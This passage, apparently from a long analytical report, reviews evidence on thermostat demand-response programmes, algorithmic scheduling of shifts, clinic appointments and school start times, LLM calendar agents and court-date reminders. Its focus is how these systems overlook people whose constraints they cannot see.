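Houses varied widely around the average. Overrides changed consumption during events by less than 1 percent in some houses and by up to 34 percent in others. One house used about 2 percent more electricity during events than it would have without the programme. A utility can tolerate a forecast that is 5 percentage points too high, but an agent that manages a single house needs to know how much overrides affect consumption in that house.

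Event hours made up about 4 percent of the simulated winter but contained about 21 percent of all overrides, so the simulated residents overrode the controller roughly six times as often per hour during events as at other times. (This 21 percent is not comparable with the 12.9 and 35 percent above, which are shares of events.) The controller provoked fewer and smaller overrides as its training went on. It could learn this by trial and error because the residents reacted whenever their modeled discomfort was high enough, and none of them slept through an event or lacked the app.

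### Why people override

In that simulation, the chance of an override depends on the indoor temperature and the time of day. For *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments*, Pathak, Kang and colleagues (2024) asked real people for their reasons, using short phone surveys of adults in 20 homes in Colorado and Massachusetts. They sent some surveys at random times and some right after a thermostat adjustment, asking what people had done in the past hour that might affect their comfort, and why.

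Of 528 responses, 220 gave a motive. In 118 of these, the person was reacting to being too hot or too cold. But 47 percent of the responses were at least partly about something other than the person's own thermal comfort. Thirty-six mentioned conditions outdoors, 18 a routine, and 19 another person, with answers such as "Wife" and "Others in the household would complain". Only one mentioned money, the reward that most thermostat programmes offer.

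These motives show that a model based only on the respondent's comfort will miss many of the reasons people adjust windows, clothing, fans and thermostats at home. The 47 percent figure can't be taken as the share of overrides with non-thermal reasons, because it covers all of those actions and the survey took place in autumn rather than during summer events.

The survey categories do not make that separation either. "Too hot in here" counts as a reaction to temperature whatever the reason behind it, and the category for other people, by design, does not record why the other person wanted the change. The surveys also stopped between ten at night and seven in the morning to avoid waking anyone. That rule assumes people sleep at night, so the nurse would have received his surveys during the day, while he was asleep.

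### The evidence that most households do well

The best case for automation comes from a study by Blonz and colleagues. In August 2019, ecobee invited a random group of its Ontario customers to turn on a set of thermostat features called Eco+. One feature precools the home when electricity is cheap and lets it warm up when electricity is expensive, from 11 a.m. to 5 p.m. The customers already had smart thermostats and did not know they were in an experiment. The analysis covers 1,319 thermostats whose owners received the invitation and 814 whose owners did not.

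Customers used a slider from 1 to 5 to limit the changes the feature could make, with higher settings allowing larger changes. A setting of 1 effectively turned the feature off. The slider started at 4, but set-up asked each customer to choose a setting, which they could change later. They could also override the thermostat at any time.

Only 367 of the invited households activated the feature, mostly because many people did not enter their utility or tariff during set-up. Blonz and colleagues therefore compared everyone who was invited with everyone who was not, which keeps the comparison random. The invited homes ran their air conditioners for 1.73 fewer minutes in each peak hour. Because the invitation increased the share of homes with the feature on by only about 24 percentage points on average over the period, they scaled up this difference to estimate the effect among actual users,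 which was about 7.3 fewer minutes an hour. This is an 88 percent cut from the 8.25 minutes in homes without the feature.

The setpoint rose by 1.68 °F (0.9 °C) on average during peak hours. To measure discomfort, the researchers took the gap between the actual temperature and the household's usual setting for that hour, and counted it only if a sensor had detected movement:

discomfort = average of |T − T\*| over the hour × M

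Here T is the indoor temperature, T\* is the usual setting, and M is 1 if anyone moved within range of a sensor during that hour and 0 otherwise. By this measure, discomfort rose by only 0.20 to 0.25 °F (0.11 to 0.14 °C) in peak hours. The increase came entirely from the third of households most often at home, where it averaged 0.5 to 0.6 °F between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. The other two thirds had no significant increase, because the feature had mainly turned off cooling when nobody was home.

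Each household saved between 22 and 29 Canadian cents a day, or about C$20 to C$27 over a summer. The savings were small, but most people noticed no downside. If 24,000 Ontario homes used the feature, peak demand on an average summer afternoon would fall by an estimated 8 to 11 megawatts.

In a Canadian field experiment, automation reduced electricity use far more than asking people to act. *Take the Load Off* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which ran for 17 months with a utility and about 1,000 households. In one programme, the utility automatically turned down heaters, water heaters and car chargers during events, and households could cancel this with a button in an app. In a second, households had the same equipment but had to turn it down themselves through the app. In a third, households had no such equipment and acted by hand. Electricity use during events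 fell by 26.3 percent in the automatic programme, 4.8 percent in the second and 5.3 percent in the third.

Households in the automatic programme saved electricity even when they were paying attention. On event days when they opened the app, where the cancel button was in plain view, they cut their use by 25 percent, compared with 22 percent on event days when they didn't open it. Most people who looked apparently chose not to cancel.

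### What a low override rate can show

Blonz and colleagues interpret the small number of overrides as a sign of willingness. They say customers who are often at home accept about one degree Fahrenheit of discomfort in return for 37 to 57 Canadian cents. But people might leave a setting alone because changing it is a bother rather than because they like it, which is known as default bias. Blonz and colleagues offer several responses to this objection.

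Discomfort climbed quickly in the minutes before an override, so people did act when they got uncomfortable, and acting can't have been very hard. Customers also moved the slider in both directions. Of the 318 who changed it, 55 percent lowered it and 45 percent raised it, asking for more savings and less comfort. Only 7 percent of enrolled households turned the feature off during the study by moving the slider to 1. They conclude that their results reflect more than default bias, though they don't deny that defaults play some part. (Seventy-two percent of customers kept the slider where they had first set it, and the average stayed just below 4.)

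These are good arguments about the typical customer, but they leave open whether a minority could not take part safely or comfortably.

The 5 percent override rate comes from a comparison of the two groups before the invitations went out, when nobody had Eco+, so it largely counts people correcting their own schedules and doesn't really measure how they reacted to the feature. Blonz and colleagues also left out days on which a household had already put its thermostat on hold by ten in the morning. Someone who expected a bad afternoon and set a hold at breakfast would not count as overriding.

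The discomfort measure has a larger gap. If nobody moves near a sensor for an hour, M is 0 and so is the measured discomfort, whatever the temperature. The sleeping nurse would again register as absent, and so might someone too ill to get up, unless the household has put a sensor in the bedroom. Blonz and colleagues acknowledge that their finding about empty homes follows partly from how discomfort is measured. The usual setting T\* is an average from July, so it is also out of date for anyone who fell ill or had a baby in August.

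An average can hide large effects on a few households even when the sensors work. An average increase of half a degree among households that are often at home could mean half a degree for each of them, or 4 degrees for one in eight and nothing for the rest. The published confidence intervals describe the uncertainty in the average, not how the discomfort is spread across households.

People with constraints could also stay out of the sample. Besides the 7 percent who later turned the feature off, 100 of the 1,151 enrolled households chose the lowest slider setting during set-up. Some of them may have known that they could not let the house warm up. The design let them protect themselves without explaining why, which is a point in its favour. But the mild results therefore describe people who had a choice, and may not carry over to a programme in which the utility picks the temperature.

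Bailey and colleagues report results that further complicate the view that households' responses show their willingness to save electricity. They randomly assigned eligible households to programmes, although households could decline the offer. Most people in both programmes did nothing, which led to a large cut in electricity use in the automatic programme and none in the app programme. If inaction showed what people wanted, the first group would have wanted to save electricity and the second would not, even though both had the same equipment and rewards. Bailey and colleagues conclude that the effort of responding is the main barrier. Roughly doubling the larger rewards made no significant difference.

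Someone might put up with a slightly warm room for an afternoon to avoid the effort of pressing a button, but that effort is unlikely to stop someone in dangerous heat. So silence from a person who is awake, informed and able to use the app is decent evidence that nothing serious is wrong. But as with the silent households in the earlier example, an agent seldom knows whether all three conditions hold. Researchers from the University of California, Davis interviewed nine participants in the California trials. None of those with the first brand of thermostat, who were all new to smart thermostats, had noticed a notification in the app or on the device.

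### What happened to overrides in an emergency

Persuasion also affects override rates. In *Digital Dispatch and Demand Response during Grid Emergencies*, Anderson, Brewer and Ramadhani (2025) studied a heatwave that led California's grid operator to ask the public to save electricity on ten consecutive days, from 31 August to 9 September 2022. They compared 3,274 California households enrolled in automated programmes with households in four neighbouring states.

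For the first six days, the appeals went out mainly through social media and to people who had signed up for them. Automated events in those days raised the cooling setpoint by only an additional 0.36 °F (0.2 °C) on average, because many participants overrode them. Early in the evening of 6 September, the state sent an emergency alert to 27 million phones, warning of power cuts and asking people to reduce nonessential use "if health allows". After the alert, automated events raised the setpoint by an additional 1.07 °F (0.6 °C), about three times as much. Anderson and colleagues attribute the larger increase to fewer overrides.

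This suggests that many of the earlier overrides came from people who preferred a cooler house but could manage without one, since they changed their minds once they understood what was at stake. It supports the view of Blonz and colleagues that overriding is partly a matter of willingness.

The thermostat data contain no health records, so they cannot show whether everyone who stopped overriding was safe in the heat, or how many frail people put up with it for fear of causing a blackout. Anderson and colleagues cite research by He and Tanaka (2023), who found that an energy-saving campaign in Japan after a nuclear accident increased temperature-related deaths. Blackouts can also kill people who depend on cooling, so a utility can't avoid the danger just by asking households to cut back less. The words "if health allows" were a sensible compromise because people could exempt themselves without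 telling anyone. But the words only help those who recognize that they are at risk, because a thermostat that has already received its new setpoint doesn't apply the condition for them.

### Prices that penalize people who are at home

Time-of-use pricing leaves the thermostat alone and charges people for not changing it. Suppose a household uses 20 kilowatt-hours a day at a flat price of 15 cents, so it pays $3.00. A new tariff charges 30 cents in peak hours and 10 cents otherwise. If s is the share of its electricity that the household uses in peak hours, its daily bill becomes

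20 × (0.10 + 0.20 × s) = 2 + 4s dollars.

A household breaks even when s, the share of its electricity used in peak hours, is 25 percent. A couple who are out all day and use 15 percent in peak hours pay $2.60, saving money without shifting anything. Someone who is at home because of a disability and uses 40 percent in peak hours pays $3.60, which is 20 percent more than before. To get back to the old bill, they would have to move 3 kilowatt-hours out of the hottest part of the day, when cooling may be most of what they use.

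White and Sintov (2020), in *Health and financial impacts of demand-side response measures differ across sociodemographic groups*, studied a randomized pilot with 7,487 households in the southwestern United States. Time-of-use prices raised bills more for households with elderly or disabled members than for other households. The prices were also associated with worse health outcomes for households with disabled or ethnic-minority members than for their counterparts. Because the pilot assigned prices at random, these differences are hard to explain by who chooses to sign up for such prices.

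The groups are still only a rough guide to individual constraints. Many older people can easily shift their use, and plenty of young, healthy people, such as the nurse, cannot. Income is even harder to interpret. Bailey and colleagues found that lower-income households tended to cut their use more during events, while Bourg and colleagues found no significant difference in how thermostats responded in low-income areas, at least for the brand where they could compare. A larger cut could mean that a poorer household has more flexibility, but it could equally mean that the household needs the money more and puts up with a greater burden to get it.

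Staying on a tariff is weak evidence that it suits someone. *Default Effects and Follow-On Behavior* (Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues, 2021) studied a Sacramento utility that invited one random group of customers to join time-varying prices and enrolled another group unless they opted out. About 20% of the first group joined, while more than 90% of the second group stayed. So the default determined which prices roughly 70% of customers paid.

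On average, the customers who stayed only because of the default used less electricity when prices were high, though their response was smaller than the volunteers'. Many of them evidently could shift some of their use, and a utility can fairly count this in favour of automatic enrolment. But the average doesn't show how many of the rest tried to do so and failed, or never noticed that their prices had changed. An agent that finds its user on a time-of-use tariff should therefore not assume that the user chose it or has any use they can shift.

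### Locked thermostats in Colorado

On 30 August 2022, the day before the California appeals began, about 22,000 Xcel Energy customers in Colorado lost control of their thermostats for several hours. They had joined a programme called AC Rewards, which paid $100 for enrolling and $25 a year after that. A power plant outage had left the utility short of electricity on a hot afternoon. Customers who tried to turn the cooling back up saw only a message about an energy emergency. The television station Denver7 reported complaints from people whose homes had reached 88 °F (31 °C).

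The company pointed out that customers had chosen to join the programme for the payments, and said this was the first time in six years that people had been unable to override. Both points matter. Nobody had enrolled these customers by default, and they had accepted money in return for giving up some control. A utility short of power may also have to choose between warm houses for some customers and no electricity for many.

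But the utility cannot infer what a person can bear on a particular afternoon from what they agreed to when they signed up. Someone who joined in good health in 2019 might be recovering from surgery in 2022. Customers had also been able to override events for six years, so they had reason to expect that they always could, and some may have joined because of it. Once the override was gone, people with a serious reason to stay cool could not use the thermostat to do so.

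The lockout also kept any objections to the heat out of the thermostat logs, because nobody can override a locked thermostat. A system that learned from that afternoon's logs without data on the lock would classify 22,000 households as having tolerated the heat.

### Override rights and medical exemptions

Utilities can still buy this kind of control. One of the two thermostat brands in the California trials lets a programme operator block overrides during an event. Bourg and colleagues left the feature off, and every participant could override at any time. Their trials also suggest a risk in relying too heavily on overrides. In spring 2025 they adjusted the temperature every hour to follow prices, which sent people up to seven notifications per event. No thermostat completed all of its signals on any day, and the researchers suspect that people had grown tired of the notifications.

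The other common safeguard is to exempt people in advance. When California moved residential customers to time-of-use prices by default, section 745 of the state's Public Utilities Code required utilities to leave out certain customers, including those on the medical baseline allowance, unless they agreed to the change. The allowance provides extra electricity at a lower price to customers with qualifying medical needs. Section 745 also required the regulator to ensure that time-of-use prices did not cause unreasonable hardship for older or economically vulnerable customers in hot areas.

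An exemption of this kind works without anyone having to notice an event or reach a thermostat in time, so it is valuable for people who are too ill to do either. But it protects only those who know about the allowance, qualify for it and have applied. Some people will also prefer to keep an illness private. The nurse would not qualify, since he is healthy and the list does not include working nights.

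## Scheduling tools for shifts, appointments and meetings

Scheduling software usually treats a person as free at a given hour unless a record shows otherwise. Employers have records of past sales, clinics track missed appointments, and school districts keep bus routes on file, but few of them have any record of who picks up the children.

### Shifts that follow a sales forecast

Shops and restaurants need more staff at some hours than at others. Equitable Growth's *Are unpredictable schedules harming U.S. workers' health?* describes how more employers are using systems that match the number of workers on a shift to predicted customer demand. The aim is to serve the expected customers with as few paid hours as possible.

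Suppose a shop expects fewer customers on Thursday because rain is forecast. Its scheduling software cancels a four-hour shift at $16 an hour, which saves the shop $64. The worker loses that $64 and still owes $50 to the babysitter she had booked. Neither the sales forecast nor the payroll includes the babysitter's fee, so the cancellation appears only as a saving. If the software offers her Saturday evening instead and she turns it down, her record will show low availability.

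Retail and food service employ 17 percent of American workers, according to The Shift Project's *It's About Time* (2019). The sociologists Daniel Schneider and Kristen Harknett analyzed the Shift Project's survey of 27,792 hourly workers at 80 of the largest companies in these sectors. In *Consequences of Routine Work-Schedule Instability for Worker Health and Well-Being* (2019), they found that workers with unstable schedules reported more psychological distress, worse sleep and less happiness. Low pay was linked to the same problems, but much less strongly. Household money troubles explained part of the link between schedules and well-being, but conflict between work and personal life explained far more.

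A survey like this can't rule out that people who were already struggling end up in the jobs with the worst hours. *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment at the clothing chain Gap that gives firmer evidence, though mostly about the business. It covered 28 stores in San Francisco and Chicago, 19 of which changed how they scheduled. Shifts in those 19 stores got fixed start and end times, and staff worked the same shifts from week to week as far as possible (Equitable Growth, *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers' productivity*). Managers also guaranteed some workers a minimum number of hours and let staff swap shifts through an app (Equitable Growth, *Stable work hours for U.S. workers are a hidden source of profits*).

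*Stable scheduling increases sales and employee productivity, study finds* (Bauld, 2018) reported first results showing a 7 percent rise in median sales. A later analysis compared all the stores assigned to the new practices, regardless of how fully their managers had adopted them, with the rest. It found that sales rose by 3.3 percent and labour use fell by 1.8 percent, so productivity rose by 5.1 percent. Equitable Growth attributes the labour savings to greater effort and less lateness. The researchers later also reported evidence of benefits to workers' health.

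Workers who knew their hours could arrange childcare around them without their managers having to know about it. Those who could not make a shift could pass it to a colleague without giving the software a reason. This could explain the drop in lateness, but the stores made several changes at once, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered. Gap had not committed to stable scheduling when the results came out, according to HuffPost's *Steady Hours Boost Retail Worker Productivity And Sales, Study Finds*.

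### Two patients in one slot

Clinics lose time when patients miss appointments, so some overbook by giving two patients the same slot. Samorani explains in *Machine Learning and Racial Bias in Medical Appointment Scheduling* how software often chooses the patients. A model predicts who is most likely to miss an appointment, and the scheduler puts those people in the overbooked slots. Its objective is to minimize a weighted sum of patients' waiting time and the provider's overtime and idle time.

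An example with invented numbers shows why this is efficient. A doctor has two 20-minute slots left in the day and three patients. Ann turns up 95 percent of the time, while Bea and Cal each turn up 60 percent of the time. If Bea and Cal share the last slot, the doctor can expect 4.2 idle minutes, and the patients can expect to wait 7.2 minutes in total. If Ann and Bea share it instead, expected idle time rises to 8.4 minutes and waiting to 11.4. Expected overtime rises too, because both patients are more likely to turn up for the last slot. So the clinic should double-book Bea and Cal, however it weighs idle time, waiting and overtime against each other. Ann then never waits, but Bea waits six minutes on average when she comes, because Cal also comes 60 percent of the time and is ahead of her in half of those cases.

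The software treats Bea's 60 percent as a fixed trait, though it may depend on which appointment times she is offered. Suppose she misses appointments because her bus runs once an hour and her employer posts shifts three days ahead. At eight in the morning, before work, she might turn up as reliably as Ann. The prediction would then be accurate only for the times the clinic has already offered her. The longer wait may also cause her next missed appointment if she has to take unpaid time off for it.

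*Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2019) examines what happens when these predictions differ by race. If the patients with the highest predicted risk mostly belong to one group, that group gets most of the overbooked slots and the waiting that comes with them. Black patients can wait 30 percent longer than other patients, according to *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021), a release from INFORMS, the journal's publisher.

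*Overbooked and Overlooked* proposes keeping the predictions and adding a term for the racial gap in waiting time to the objective. Its abstract reports that, in tests on simulated and real data, this removed the gap completely with no significant increase in scheduling cost. That cost includes everyone's waiting time, so the method probably didn't close the gap just by making other patients wait much longer.

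This is a large improvement for little money. But it equalizes average waits between groups, so a patient with a difficult bus journey can still get the double-booked slot if others in her group wait less. It also doesn't give Bea the eight o'clock appointment, because the clinic still has no data on why she misses the others.

### Boston's school start times

In 2017, Boston's school district used an optimization model to propose new start times for its 125 schools. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin built the model at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and describe it in *From School Buses to Start Times* (2019). Transport took more than a tenth of the district's $1 billion budget. A bus can serve several schools in a morning if they start at different times, so start times affect how many buses the district needs.

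The model gives each school S a start time t(S) and looks for the set of times with the lowest total cost:

Σ c(S, t(S)) + Σ c(S, t(S), S′, t(S′))

The first sum measures how bad each time is for each school. The second runs over pairs of schools and mainly measures how easily buses can go from one to the other. There are too many combinations to check, so the algorithm picks a few schools at random, finds their best times while keeping the other schools' times fixed, and repeats this until the total stops falling.

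The costs reflected four aims that the district had drawn from public consultation. It wanted high schools to start after 8 a.m., because teenagers' body clocks make it hard to fall asleep early, and elementary schools to finish before 4 p.m. It also wanted to give priority to schools with many special-needs pupils, and to put the money saved on buses into classrooms. The plan would have cut the share of high school students starting before 8 a.m. from 74 to 6 percent, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4 p.m. from 33 to 15 percent.

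Families' working hours were not in the formula. The district had surveyed parents about start times and received more than 10,000 responses, but the model used only one number for each school at each possible time. A parent who could not leave work at two o'clock could at most shift that number slightly. The survey was also a poor way to find such parents. Mission Hill Gazette's *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community* (2018) quotes a father who said that other parents remembered only general questions, such as whether they would like an earlier start. His son's school started at 9:30, so many would say yes, but the plan moved the start to 7:15.

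One mother told the newspaper that her family had chosen a school partly because it started at 9:30, since the children's father worked nights and saw them in the morning. Their school would also have moved to 7:15. WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) describes a three-year-old with a feeding tube who needed almost two hours to get ready and travelled with a nurse. Her school would have opened 75 minutes earlier, although the district had promised exceptions for schools with many medically fragile pupils. Other parents faced thousands of dollars in after-school care costs. Some were pleased, including a mother at the same school who looked forward to having her children home earlier.

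The district published the times on 7 December 2017 and withdrew them on 22 December, after more than 8,000 people had signed a petition. The superintendent wrote that the changes had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended".

### The designers' defence

Bertsimas and colleagues point out that the existing times were unfair too. Elementary schools started later in richer neighbourhoods, and poorer high school students were more likely to start very early. Route Fifty (2019) reports that 30 percent of Black students started before eight, compared with 10 percent of white students. Parents also disagreed so much, even within a school, that any start time would have angered some of them. Raising the average satisfaction score by one point could take dozens of extra buses.

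Joi Ito co-signed a newspaper article against the plan but changed his mind after meeting its designers. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, he recalls that the designers showed him a photograph of the protesters, nearly all of them white, in a district where about 15 percent of families were white. He concluded that the plan was better for most people, and that those who gained from it had paid less attention than those who lost.

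This matters because an agent that learns from complaints will learn most about the people who are good at complaining. But privileged families were not the only opponents. The Boston branch of the civil rights organization NAACP and two other groups objected that parents of colour more often had low-paid jobs with little flexibility, and could not arrange their day around a school that closed at 1:15 or 1:55. *Read the letter from the NAACP* (2017) quotes their argument, which also supported later starts for high schools. The new times were unworkable for some poor families, even if the old ones were unfair to poor families on average.

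The survey would not have established how many. Bertsimas and colleagues found that response rates were lower at schools with more disadvantaged students, so the families with the least room to adjust were probably underrepresented in both the survey and the photograph.

The designers also argue that families' concerns can be added to the model as further objectives. Ito adds that the designers could have limited extreme cases, such as schools finishing at 1:30. The model could therefore have included such limits, but somebody had to know which ones to add. The Regulatory Review's *Defining Equity in Algorithmic Change* reports that the losses from withdrawing the plan included up to $15 million a year in savings and better health for high school students who still had to start well before eight.

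### Turning what people say into constraints

Scheduling meetings is easier, because the person who knows the constraints is usually the one using the tool. *I Want It That Way* (Lawless, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) began with a diary study to identify those constraints, in which 64 employees of a large technology company recorded the meetings they arranged over a week, 114 in all. Participants wrote each request as if to a chatbot, entered the details into an ordinary calendar tool, and then explained what was wrong with the times it suggested.

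The meeting's length was missing from 57 percent of the requests and the time frame from 28 percent. The calendars were also incomplete. Participants mentioned school runs, holidays they had not entered, and colleagues whose real working hours differed from the hours shown. One participant couldn't tell whether the blocks in other people's calendars were meetings or time set aside to work alone.

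The researchers then built MeetMate, which combines a language model with an optimizer. The user types something like "not before ten, I have to drop off my kids". The language model checks whether the system has the data to apply this, and if so writes a short function f(t) that returns 1 for times that satisfy the constraint and 0 for the rest. It also gives the constraint a place in a ranked list. The optimizer scores every candidate time and proposes the best:

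t\* = the time t that maximizes Σ wᵢ · fᵢ(t)

The weights wᵢ make each constraint count for more than all lower-ranked constraints combined. With four constraints, weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 would do this.

No constraint is therefore absolute, and each one's rank depends on how the user phrases it. In one of the paper's examples, a constraint worded with "need" ranks first, while the same constraint worded with "if possible" ranks fourth. Someone who has to get a child to school but politely writes "after ten if possible" could lose out to three colleagues' mild preferences.

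Lawless and colleagues tested the parts of the system on constraints from the diaries, using GPT-3 and GPT-4.

| Test | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly judged whether the system could apply the constraint | 81.8% | 79.8% |
| Wrote code that ran | 95.3% | 97.2% |
| Times the code accepted that really satisfied the constraint | 95.5% | 95.8% |
| Suitable times that the code accepted | 92.6% | 94.0% |

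These results are good for 2023 models, and current models write much better code. The system was weakest at identifying information it lacked, which it got wrong about one time in five.

Ten people then tried MeetMate on deliberately difficult tasks set at a fictional company. The researchers counted 14 errors, eight of them in the generated code. In one, the user asked for a meeting after 11 a.m. and the code accepted only times before 11. Better models will make fewer mistakes like this. In another, the user and the model had different ideas of when the afternoon begins, which better programming alone won't fix. Users could not see the code, so they had to guess what had gone wrong. When the code had an inequality reversed, one participant came up with a plausible but wrong theory of how the system counted 24 hours.

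The trial also showed that proposing a specific time can reveal constraints the user has not mentioned. One participant had said throughout that the first available time was best, but refused a late-afternoon slot, explaining that their working day had started at seven. Nobody had asked about this, and the participant had not thought of it until the slot appeared on the screen.

### Language-model agents with a calendar

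Newer agents can read calendars and send invitations themselves, so their built-in assumptions matter more. One of the test agents in *Simplicity is Enough* (2026), a paper on improving prompts, looks up the participants' existing events in Outlook and books a meeting if it finds no conflict. It assumes 30 minutes if the request gives no length, and it never books weekends. These defaults are sensible for an office, where the meetings in the diary study averaged 35 minutes. But the nurse's calendar is empty while he sleeps, so the agent would offer those hours. It would also rule out Sundays, when he may be free.

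An agent could instead learn from past decisions. *PEARL* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten invented users, each with a year of clashing invitations. The agent accepted one of up to five events and then received feedback, but it could not see the rules behind the user's priorities. Over 104 decisions per user, GPT-5 chose wrongly 35 percent of the time. This is far better than guessing among five events, which would be wrong 80 percent of the time, but GPT-5's error rate fell by only about 9 percent between the first and last quarters of the year. Giving models a longer history did not reliably help. Li and colleagues also trained a smaller agent to keep and update a written list of the user's priorities, and its average error rate was 55 percent lower than that of the strongest alternative.

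Both the test and the training assume that the user can attend one of the events. The agent must accept exactly one and cannot answer "none of these", so it would have no correct option if the user had to stay home with a sick child. Real users also rarely grade every decision their assistant makes.

When several people's agents negotiate, each has to decide how much to reveal. In *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents arranged five meetings across private calendars. Some appointments could not be moved, and moving the others carried a penalty of 1, 2 or 3. The instructions forbade agents to share the exact penalties but allowed them to describe a time as difficult.

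GPT-5.4 Mini revealed little about its user's calendar and did badly when costs varied. Its avoidable cost averaged 1.49 per game, compared with 0.24 to 0.59 for the other six models, and was also the most unevenly divided. It reported free times about as often as the others but mentioned its own costs or constraints much less often (6.3 percent compared with 29.2 percent). Llama 4 Maverick revealed even less overall but had the fairest results, so privacy alone does not explain GPT-5.4 Mini's poor results. To protect a user's time, an agent may have to say that an hour is hard to give up, but it can do so without giving the reason.

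An agent with complete information can still get a poor outcome for its user. In Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026), agents were given scores showing how much their user liked each time slot. They nearly always booked the meeting, but on average at a time in the worse half of the range available to the user. Telling GPT-5.4 to argue harder for the user raised its result by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one run, GPT-4.1 accepted the first proposal although it clashed with a meeting already in the calendar. The benchmark tested how well agents stand up for known interests, not whether they can find hidden limits, but the results suggest that an agent that learns about the school run may still book a meeting at that time.

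### Who can object, and when

These tools differ in how soon a person can point out an impossible plan, and in what it costs to do so.

| Tool | When people learn of the plan | How they can object | What it costs them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift software | When the roster appears or changes | Refuse the shift, or swap it where the employer allows | Lost pay, or a favour from a colleague |
| Clinic overbooking | In the waiting room, if at all | Leave or complain | The appointment, or more time |
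| Boston's school times | About nine months ahead | Petitions, letters and meetings | Days of organizing with other families |
| MeetMate | Before the organizer books | Type a sentence | Less than a minute |

Early notice was not enough in Boston. Parents had months to prepare, and the district suggested after-school programmes, letters to employers and transfers to other schools. But as WBUR noted, it did not offer to change any individual school's start time. Families who could not manage had to oppose the whole plan, and when they won, high school students lost their later start. Gap's shift-swap app, by contrast, let one worker get out of a shift while the rest of the roster stayed in place.

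Patients are worst off because they may never learn that the clinic double-booked them. A wait caused by double-booking looks the same to them as a doctor running late, so the clinic gets no objections to learn from.

MeetMate makes it easy for the organizer to object to a suggested time, though the organizer, as Lawless and colleagues note, usually has more say over the time than anyone else. It represents the other participants only as free or busy. A junior colleague who has to pick up a child at five may get the invitation after the organizer has chosen the time, and must then either decline or explain. An agent working for that colleague could object during the negotiation without giving the reason, if it knew about the pick-up.

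## Nudges and automated saving when people cannot comply

Bea, the patient in the overbooking example, might get a text from her clinic the day before each appointment. The text will help if she has been missing appointments because she forgets them, but not if her employer keeps changing her shifts, because she will still have to work.

People who design nudges, such as reminders, simpler forms or new defaults, usually assume that users are like the forgetful Bea, who could act and mostly wants to, but forgets, delays or drifts. This is often true, and a cheap nudge can then help a lot. It helps much less when someone lacks the money, has no transport, cannot leave a child alone or is too ill to go out.

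### What a reminder can change

Suppose people keep an appointment only if they remember it and are able to go. Let m be the share who remember and k the share who are able, and assume forgetting is equally common among those who can and cannot go. Attendance is then m × k. Raising m to m′ with a reminder adds k(m′ − m) to attendance, while raising k to k′ by removing a barrier adds m(k′ − k).

Take two groups in which 80 percent remember, and send everyone a reminder that works perfectly.

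| Share able to go | Attendance before | Attendance after | Missed appointments prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 76% | 95% | 79% |
| 50% | 40% | 50% | 17% |

Attendance rises by a quarter in both groups, so a clinic that reports only this figure cannot tell how many patients were unable to come. The share of missed appointments that the reminder prevents is more informative, but it gives only an upper limit on that number, because some of those who still miss appointments will have changed their minds or never received the message.

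The formula also predicts that a free ride does little for people who forget. Barriers combine in the same multiplicative way, so a mother who needs both a ride and a babysitter gains nothing from the ride alone. A trial of one remedy can therefore fail even if the remedy removes a real barrier.

### Reminders for court dates

Researchers have tried both reminders and free transport to reduce missed hearings in American courts. A defendant who misses a hearing may face an arrest warrant and jail. These penalties are based on the assumption that defendants weigh them before deciding whether to come. Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020), in *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court*, explored whether defendants miss court through simple human error instead. They redesigned New York City's summons form so that the important information stood out, and sent text reminders. These changes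 cut missed court dates by 13 to 21 percent and led to 30,000 fewer warrants over three years.

*Automated Reminders Reduce Incarceration for Missed Court Dates* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trial with 5,709 clients of the public defender in Santa Clara County, California. About half, chosen at random, received texts seven days, three days and one day before each hearing. At the first hearing, judges issued warrants for 12.1 percent of clients without reminders and 9.7 percent of those with them. Reminders also reduced the share of clients jailed over a missed date from 6.6 to 5.2 percent. The texts cost about 60 cents per client per case, or roughly $24 for each warrant avoided at the first hearing.

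That is a very good return, though five earlier trials had given mixed results, ranging from a 39 percent fall in missed dates to an 8 percent rise in warrants that could easily have been due to chance. In an earlier version of their paper, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues concluded that people miss court dates because they forget or misunderstand, rather than deliberately. In the published version, they wrote only that forgetting and misunderstanding contribute. The weaker claim fits the numbers better, since about four in five warrants were still issued.

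Nobody knows how many of those four in five clients were unable to come. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues note that reminders may not help people who lack transport or childcare or who have to work. But some clients may also have forgotten despite the texts, stayed away on purpose or changed their phone number. (Of the 107 who opted out, 57 replied that the office had the wrong number.)

The reminders may also have helped some people who could not attend. The last text to clients who had not yet confirmed included a number to call if they would not be in court, and a judge who hears a good reason can decline to issue a warrant. A client with a sick child could have avoided a warrant this way without attending. The trial counted warrants, so its results cannot separate this effect from better attendance.

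Clients' replies to the reminders also predicted who would receive a warrant. About half of the clients who got reminders confirmed that they would attend, and 2.9 percent of them received a warrant at the first hearing, compared with 16.8 percent of the rest. The clients who did not confirm therefore accounted for about 85 percent of the warrants in that group. Confirming may not have caused anyone to attend, since people who expected to come were probably more likely to say so. But the correlation is enough for deciding whom to telephone. Under a thermostat programme that treats silence as consent, a missing reply would instead be a reason to proceed.

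People without housing may face barriers to attending court that a text message cannot remove. *Can Text Messages Reduce Incarceration in Rural and Vulnerable Populations?* (Owens and Sloan, 2022) tested text reminders in Shasta County, a rural part of California. Housed defendants who received them were 10 percent less likely to miss their first court date, while unhoused defendants showed no difference. However, a later abstract in the AEA RCT Registry, a register of economics experiments, says the trial could not rule out large effects on unhoused defendants in either direction. The abstract also suggests that better contact details in court records could prevent many missed dates, so some people who seem unable to comply may not have received the message.

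### Free rides that changed little

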